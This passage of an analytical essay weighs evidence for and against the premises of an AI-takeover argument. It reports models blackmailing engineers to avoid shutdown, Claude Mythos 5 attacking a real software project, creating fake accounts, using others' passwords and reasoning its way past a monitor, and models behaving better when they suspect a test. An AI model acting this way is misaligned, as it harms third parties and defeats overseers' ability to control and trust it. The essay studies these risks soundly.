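Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners are ten times as likely as other people to bring in cookies. If a coworker brings in cookies, the chance that that coworker is a poisoner rises from one in ten million to about one in a million. The cookies are evidence of a plot, but we can still eat them because poisoners are so rare.

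We know from long experience that few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AI that could take control, so Barnett and colleagues can't assume that bad goals are as rare in such AI. They are right that a list of possible bad motives isn't evidence for any of them. But the example is reassuring only if the theory was very unlikely to begin with, and the two sides disagree about that.

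Failed warnings are also evidence that people often overrate. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of an elderly politician whose chance of developing dementia is about 4% a year. Sensible people will start worrying long before the dementia develops, so several false alarms are weak evidence that it never will.

Safe generations of AI, like years without a takeover, count strongly against *T* only if *T* implied a high risk each time. A model that turns out to be safe therefore counts much more against the views of people who said it would probably be catastrophic than against the views of those who gave each model a small chance of catastrophe.

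### Claims that weak systems cannot test

Another reply is that some true claims can't be tested yet. Before the telescope, someone who said the planets were other worlds would have been right, although nobody could check. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues similarly that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument by asking for empirical evidence.

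Weak AI may give no sign of what strong AI will do. The reader S.K. points out in comments on the same essay that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, Barnett and colleagues are wrong to suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that we would catch today's AI plotting to kill everyone.

But a claim can be true even if no one has good reason to believe it. The person who guessed correctly about the planets couldn't have expected others to be 90% sure. Logic can show that a takeover follows from certain premises, but P2 and P4 are empirical, and a defender who says we can't test them yet gives up a way of supporting them. That still leaves a reason for caution, which may be all the commenter wants, but it doesn't justify MIRI's level of confidence.

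### Does current AI provide almost no data?

Thane Ruthenis takes this argument further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He argues that the word "AI" covers both the language models that critics study and the very different systems in the classic warnings, which can plan as people do, including in secret. He thinks the critics are right about language models and the warnings are right about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In his view, studying language models may be as unhelpful for aligning AGI as studying gorillas' brains would be for winning a philosophical debate with a human.

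He therefore considered language models safe, even if developers made them a thousand times larger, because they lacked the abilities that would make them revolutionary. He feared that a researcher would correctly conclude that current AI was safe, then remove some limitation without noticing that the safety had depended on it.

One critic of the post imagines that people fear an alien invasion, and scientists capture an animal about as clever as a chimpanzee from the aliens' planet and train it to be helpful and harmless. The critic thinks the result should be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis replies that a tribe that raises a friendly puppy from a nearby city learns nothing about whether the city's rulers plan to attack. Which comparison is better depends on how AGI is built. If it comes from further training of today's models, it will be more like the puppy grown up than like the city's rulers.

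A reviewer of Ruthenis's post thinks he overstates his case. Current models do so many things well that they have probably captured some of the human brain's important methods, so it seems unfair to call them irrelevant. The reviewer still agrees that the models' good behaviour does little to dispel the worry. The dangerous case combines a complicated goal, situations developers can't simulate properly, and enough ability to make a catastrophic mistake. The reviewer thought no AI of the time was in that position.

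Ruthenis predicted that language models were "not going to do anything really interesting", such as founding new scientific fields on their own. He also wrote that his view would be much less likely if an AI of broadly the same kind, while still safe, could routinely notice an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software and invent the theory to solve it.

Models have since begun to solve open mathematical problems, so his prediction about their abilities has held up badly. He could answer that he was writing about the training methods of 2023, and that developers now use much more reinforcement learning. But he also held that what these models could achieve and how dangerous they could be had "the same limit". If they have passed the limit he expected on achievement, they should also have passed the one on danger, and their behaviour is then evidence about the systems he fears. Good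 behaviour would count against his argument, and secret plotting would support it.

Anyone who keeps to the original claim can't use any evidence from current AI, including cases of deception. That leaves humanity as the only example. Ruthenis cites wars over heresies and the cruelty of isolated cultures towards each other, but most people also care about others and don't try to conquer the world.

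### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current AI. On the website of their book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that AI has strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. It lists six cases as evidence:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and resorted to blackmail.
- Several companies' models chose, in an invented scenario, to let a person die rather than be replaced.
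- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

According to the website, these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues think the cases support the opposite theory, because people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, and Hitler was human.

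Neither side said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so what models have done since has not proved either side wrong. A model learns from human writing, so it would probably pursue even very strange goals in ways that people have written about. A model with human-like drives would do the same. Blackmail may therefore be about equally likely from either kind of model, which would make its likelihood ratio close to 1.

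In a comment on Barnett and colleagues' essay, S.K. offers a better candidate, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that a Claude model playing the video game Minecraft kept walling other players into a small box to protect them, which few people would do. But someone who thinks AIs have human drives could answer that mystics have long liked spirals and that overprotective parents also go too far, so with enough ingenuity either side can explain any behavior after the fact.

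The website's most interesting argument is that ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions, even though it will explain, when asked in the abstract, that doing so is harmful. This suggests that an AI can know what is right without acting on it, as P2 requires. It doesn't show that the AI's drives are alien, since humans also act against what they know, as doctors who smoke do. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that ChatGPT may lose track of what it knows during a long conversation.

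The same page calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warns against assuming that lessons from them will carry over to superintelligence. Citing the six cases is consistent with this, up to a point. If developers train models to be nice, both theories predict niceness in ordinary conversations, so behaviour under unusual pressure is more informative. But Yudkowsky and Soares must then accept that good behaviour under pressure would count against them. They must also allow for how the cases were chosen, because six bad cases among an enormous number of conversations are weaker evidence than six bad results in tests chosen beforehand. The warning about carrying lessons over to superintelligence also applies to the alarming cases.

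Resolving the dispute wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous. S.K. says that giving AI human drives might make alignment no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay would also fear a single superintelligent human, whose preferences could conflict with everyone else's without being alien. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this by noting that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent. They argue that if that is acceptable, so is superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans.

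Alien drives might also be fairly safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes the worry about them seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because people don't have to build AI that cares about the long-term consequences of its actions. An AI that loved spirals but had no plans for the future would have little reason to take control. P2 depends less on whether a drive looks human than on whether it would lead to serious conflict if the AI had more power.

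### Is there a single correct probability?

People who agree on a likelihood ratio can disagree about the conclusion if they started from different probabilities. Suppose two people start at 5% and 60%, and a year of observing AI has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. They end the year at 4.8% and 58.8%. After twenty such years, if each year's evidence were independent, they would be at 1.9% and 35%.

Some argue that for unprecedented catastrophes this gap may never close, even between perfect reasoners. Asteroid impacts are different, they say, because new observations of orbits lead every reasonable scientist towards the same estimate. Such a probability is "canonical", meaning it is stable across reasonable ways of looking at the problem. They say the probability of an AI takeover isn't canonical, because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety fit the record so far equally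 well.

The starting probabilities could come from a rule that favours simple theories, such as one that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it as a computer program. But the length of the program depends on the programming language. If the theory that predicts disaster is ten bits shorter than the theory that predicts safety in one language and ten bits longer in another, the odds on disaster are 1,024 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 1,024 in the second. Which theory seems simpler to a person likewise depends on how they think. Yudkowsky finds it simple to suppose that a powerful agent pursues the wrong goal, while an economist might find it simpler to suppose that institutions adapt.

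New evidence may even increase disagreement. If a model discovers thousands of security flaws, one person may see it as a dangerous hacker, while another may see it as a way to repair the world's software.

A critic of this argument imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They can still work out that it would kill them. The reply is that they understand gravity and collisions, whereas people disagree about the basic mechanism in the case of AI. That is a fair description of the present, but the disagreement may not last, because theories of how training shapes goals can predict different experimental results even if their predictions have all been the same so far.

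An event can have a computable probability even if nobody could confirm it by watching for a limited time. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that heads will at some point stop appearing for good is exactly zero, although no finite number of tosses could confirm that they had stopped. This weakens the argument that "permanent" loss of control has no computable probability because nobody can confirm permanence. The practical difficulty is that people may mean different things by losing control, and so give probabilities for different events.

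The argument shows that a precise probability of AI takeover partly reflects its author's starting assumptions. Some estimates are still less reasonable than others, because the people making them ignore evidence or contradict their other beliefs. The argument is an equally strong objection to confident estimates of 1% and 99%.

People who disagree sharply about how likely the takeover theory is to be true can still make progress if they agree in advance on an event that is much more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose both accept that if the theory is true, there is a 60% chance that some AI will illicitly acquire $100 million worth of computing power within ten years, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. Someone who initially gave the theory a 5% chance of being true should raise that to 39% if the event happens, and someone who gave it 60% should lower that to 39%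 if it doesn't.

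## What would support or undermine each premise, and what has been observed?

People who disagree about the whole takeover argument can still agree on tests for its separate premises. These observations would raise or lower confidence in P1 to P4, and in S4, the step of the succession argument that connects intelligence with power:

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
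| P1: people will build highly capable agents | Agents complete longer and more open-ended projects without help | Agents stop improving for years despite heavy investment, or customers prefer AI that doesn't plan |
| P2: some will have seriously conflicting goals | The same unwanted goal explains a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations and survives attempts to train it away | Good behaviour carries over from training to very different situations, even when a model sees no sign of a test |
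| P3: such goals give reason to take control | Agents with all sorts of tasks gather more power than the tasks need, and keep it afterwards | Agents pass up safe and easy chances to gain power that would help them |
| P4: they will succeed | AI beats prepared defenders who have AI of their own, and holds on after they discover it | Defenders with weaker AI regularly find and remove stronger AI |
| S4: the most intelligent gain resources and power | Organisations that let AI decide grow faster, and their owners lose the ability to overrule it | AI handles more and more resources, but people still overrule and replace it easily |

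P1 has gained the most support. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models worked on a security exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, with no human intervening between their actions. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI, reports that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. P1 would be beyond reasonable doubt if an agent ran a research programme or a political campaign for a year and did better than the best human teams.

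### Do models have consistent preferences?

P2 assumes that AI systems have goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models at least have consistent preferences. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which of the two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

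They then looked for the utility function that best fitted each model's answers, allowing for some wavering. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. A poor fit means that the model has no stable ranking.

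The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed the kind of circle that a money pump exploits. Random answers would produce 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as the expected utility formula requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

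This is the partial move towards maximising expected utility that Bales anticipated. Consistency alone gives little support to P2, but some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Such results may be weak evidence of what a model would do. The models had to answer "A" or "B" whether or not they had a view, and a person who had to answer thousands of these questions would also end up with a ranking, but would never act on parts of it. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside the training. If developers can find bad preferences and correct them this way, P2 becomes less likely.

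In the same study, models' preferences became more alike with size, even across companies, probably because the models learn from much of the same text. That makes it less likely that well-behaved systems could protect us from a few misaligned ones.

### Do errors follow a pattern?

A misaligned agent fails in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' failure is like that and how much is mere inconsistency. They used a standard way of dividing up error:

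error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 10, a model that outputs 14 every time has a squared error of 4² = 16, all from bias, and looks as if it is aimed at the wrong target. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its errors don't suggest a wrong target.

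Hägele and colleagues gave models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, although about as accurate.

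Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of small models or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their systematic errors (bias) fell faster than their inconsistent errors (variance), so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

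Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would lower confidence in P2, but variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the model becomes more reliable, with less bias and less variance. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 8 to 4, variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 80%.

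They also chose tasks with right answers, where they think developers had specified the goal well. They fear that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as the other errors shrink, and P2 is mostly about those cases. Variance is also easier to remove than bias, since averaging 32 attempts cuts variance to a thirty-second of its size and leaves bias unchanged. An agent can't average actions that it can take only once, but it could compare many plans before acting.

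The results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because people with firm opinions also make careless mistakes in long calculations. The results may matter more for P4 than for P2, because taking over the world would be a very long and difficult task, and an AI that becomes more erratic as its tasks get longer would probably fail at it, whatever its goals.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

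In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", which put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. Some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these dilemmas as a case study in how to train models not to behave this way.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good behaviour cut its rate of blackmail on one test from 22% to 15%. When the same examples included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that closely imitated the test.

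Giving advice is different from deciding whether to blackmail someone, so good behaviour carried over to a new situation here. This supports the comparison of AI training to upbringing. Explaining the behaviour might also rule out some of the motives that fit it, which may help with the problem of the AI that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

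The summary appeared in May 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, had attacked a real software project during a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When asked, the model often said that the attack would harm a real person, but carried it out anyway. One possible explanation is that its alignment training carried over well to answering direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. The researchers didn't have the training details they needed to check this.

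Compared with GPT-4o's answer about tumours, this is clearer evidence of a gap between what a model knows about morality and what it does. But P2 requires a large and lasting gap.

These results should make people less confident that training can hardly influence what an AI ends up wanting, and more confident that it leaves gaps developers don't notice. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. On balance, P2 is only slightly more or less likely than before, because nobody has shown that the gaps amount to a goal in serious conflict with ours.

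In a decisive test, each side would first write down its predictions. The model would then be put in dozens of situations that were unlike its training and that it couldn't tell from real use. If a single unwanted goal predicted its choices better than the theory that it was just trying to finish its work, that would strongly support P2. If the model kept behaving well even where misbehaviour would have helped it and nobody seemed to be watching, that would seriously weaken P2.

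### Blackmail to avoid shutdown

The blackmail also bears on P3, because a model that resists shutdown resembles Omohundro's chess robot. The models had been given ordinary office work and had not been programmed to protect themselves. But Omohundro allowed that designers might counteract such drives, and Anthropic has apparently done so, at least on this test. Newer models might also do better on it because they have learned to recognise the scenario, which has been famous since 2025.

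The original rates are weak evidence of how often AI would behave this way at work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the aim of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". A vivid demonstration can be accurate, but a scenario designed to bring out a behaviour shows only that the behaviour can happen, which is the weak version of Omohundro's thesis.

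### Do larger models want more power?

Mazeika and colleagues tested P3 more directly by checking whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences followed this pattern more closely. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

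An agent that values things as means to an end might value power, so the researchers also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, and this preference neither grew nor shrank with capability. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, though there were exceptions.

This counts against a violent takeover more than a gradual one. In the scenario where AI-run firms grow from holding 1% of the world's resources to holding half, the firms coerce nobody, so a model that avoids force might still run one.

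The theorems about avoiding shutdown apply to agents that care a lot about the future. To measure how much models care about it, the researchers offered them a choice between $1,000 now and some other sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after *n* months is worth 1/(1 + *kn*) of its immediate value. If *k* were 0.1, to take an illustrative value, a reward would be worth 45% of its immediate value after one year and 14% after five. If it instead lost the same proportion every year, it would be worth only 2% after five. GPT-4o therefore gives the distant future more weight than its discounting over the first year would suggest. However, the experiment only covered delays of up to five years, which is short compared with how long an AI might plan to stay in control of the world.

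The most worrying result concerns goal protection. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed, and larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the preference was strong. Omohundro predicted this, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. All these results come from asking models what they prefer, and Mythos 5 shows how far a model's answers can differ from its actions.

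### An attack during a safety test

The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

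In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to The Record, the institute partly blamed its own "evaluation design choices" but also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

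The model had described the person it was attacking as a simulated character. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the attack, adding facts to the model's notes on its earlier work that suggested or stated that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even after 16, it attacked in every replay. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

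The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument that the model made about whether the person was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

This failure doesn't fit the "hot mess" picture of AI, because the attack recurred in every replay, which makes it bias rather than variance in Hägele and colleagues' terms. But it wasn't a determined bid for power either, because the model gave up the attack in 22 of 25 replays once its notes contained a clear instruction to stop.

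Anthropic found something similar in four incidents of its own. Its models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 needed an account on a public website. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number.

This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody had given the model a goal of acquiring money, but money would have helped with its task. The model also used some passwords belonging to other people, for the same reason.

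The incidents don't support the further claim that AI will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Another model, an internal one, stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as bad. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct, because the model probably couldn't reach the internet in most of those transcripts.

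### Better trained, or better at spotting tests?

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
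| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 after Mythos 5, so its models seem to have improved greatly. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

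Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of situations it doesn't recognise as tests. It would attack in 1% of tests, the same rate as Opus 5, but in 10% of real situations. Nobody knows whether any of these models behaves this way, and a low attack rate in tests can't settle the question.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Some evidence supports training. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model's reasoning became less biased on a test it had not trained on. In Anthropic's own simulation of one incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

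That 30% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than usual, but one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. GPT-6 Astra likewise stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. A model can also wrongly convince itself that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did.

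OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, with rates rising from 0% to 7% to 32%. This may be partly because they became more able to carry out an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, not that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds. Such models might attack more often as the obstacles become easier to overcome. We would expect this connection between P3 and P4 if agents attempt more when they are more likely to succeed.

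The evidence has raised confidence in P3, that agents will find power useful for ordinary goals and sometimes pursue it against their instructions. It gives little support to the premise missing between P3 and P4, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The misbehavior observed so far looks more like breaking rules to finish an assigned task than like plotting to take control.

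Researchers could test whether agents seek power only to complete their tasks by giving them many different tasks in which extra money, access or computing power would help, then observing what they do after finishing. An agent that wanted these things only for its task would have no further use for them. If agents with unrelated tasks kept what they had gained, hid it or went on to acquire more, that would be evidence of the kind of power-seeking that a takeover requires. The test would work only if the agents didn't recognise it, and keeping them from recognising it is becoming the hardest part of any such experiment.

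### From a computer network to the world

Of the skills researchers have measured carefully, hacking is the most relevant to P4. In spring 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The length of the hacking tasks AI can complete is growing fast, so the fact that it can't yet break into a particular network offers little reassurance.

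Even an AI that could break into every network would be a long way from controlling the world. A company that discovers an intruder can disconnect its machines and restore them from backups. The AI would still depend on people for electricity and hardware. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A takeover would also require keeping control, which simulated attacks don't test because they end once the attacker reaches its target.

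Fairly mundane obstacles have also held models back. Mythos 5 never bought its phone number, though it found another way to get an account. In some of the institute's simulations, website checks meant to keep out automated visitors stopped it. A more capable model might get past these easily, and the conspirators Karnofsky imagines would have hundreds of millions of copies to work on the problem.

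The incidents are more worrying as evidence about human supervision. One of the four that Anthropic describes happened in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. Anthropic also found that an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because it accepted the model's dishonest claim that the target was simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

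Agents can also learn a lot about their supervisors. UK AISI put an agent in a closed test environment. Despite some precautions, it worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the agent's operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute has also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

People remained in charge throughout. They investigated the incidents, tightened security and stopped enabling internet access by default in the institute's cyber tests. An AI trying to escape their control might have made this much harder, but none of the AIs involved seems to have tried.

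P4 has therefore become somewhat more plausible, because AI has become better at one of the things a takeover would probably involve and supervisors have been slower than they should be. The evidence has little bearing on whether AI could keep control against determined opposition.

No safe experiment could fully test that claim, but an exercise lasting several months could test part of it. AI attackers would face defenders who had AI of their own and knew that an attack was under way. The main measure would be how much the attackers still controlled a month after the defenders first noticed them. Confidence in P4 should rise if each generation of AI kept control for longer, even against defenders with the newest tools. It should fall if defenders always recovered within days, though an AI could lose on purpose to seem weak.

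### Are decisions passing to AI?

S4 is much harder to test in a laboratory because it concerns whole societies. The best evidence would be a long record of who makes decisions and who can reverse them. UK AISI has analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform. Work like this can show how much people delegate, but delegating a decision doesn't necessarily mean losing control of it. For example, autopilots do most of the flying on long flights, and pilots can still switch them off.

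The same goes for the computing power and electricity that AI uses. OpenAI's agents used a great deal of both on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the company chose the problem and could have stopped the work.

What happened to Mythos 5 counts slightly against S4. It could do things on a computer network that very few people can, but it had no money, phone number or legal standing. People who had all three changed the conditions under which it worked. This supports the objection that intelligence brings power only to those who also have allies, rights and property. But the evidence comes from one model over a few months, while S4 is about the long run, when people may have given AI some of these things because it was profitable.

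The evidence so far has done little to support or undermine S4. To test it, researchers would need to compare firms where AI makes the main decisions with similar firms where people do. Faster growth among the AI-run firms would support the first half of S4, that resources go to the most intelligent. Researchers would also need to record how often owners overrule the AI, and whether the owners or the AI decide how to spend the profits.

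Regular drills could test whether people are losing control irreversibly. Once a year, a bank or a government department could switch off the AI that makes its decisions, go back to human judgement for a week and measure how long it took to work normally again. If recovery took a day at first, a month a few years later, and eventually so long that nobody dared to hold the drill, power would be passing to AI even if every law still put people in charge. If recovery still took a day when AI was making ten times as many decisions, the owners would still be able to switch it off.
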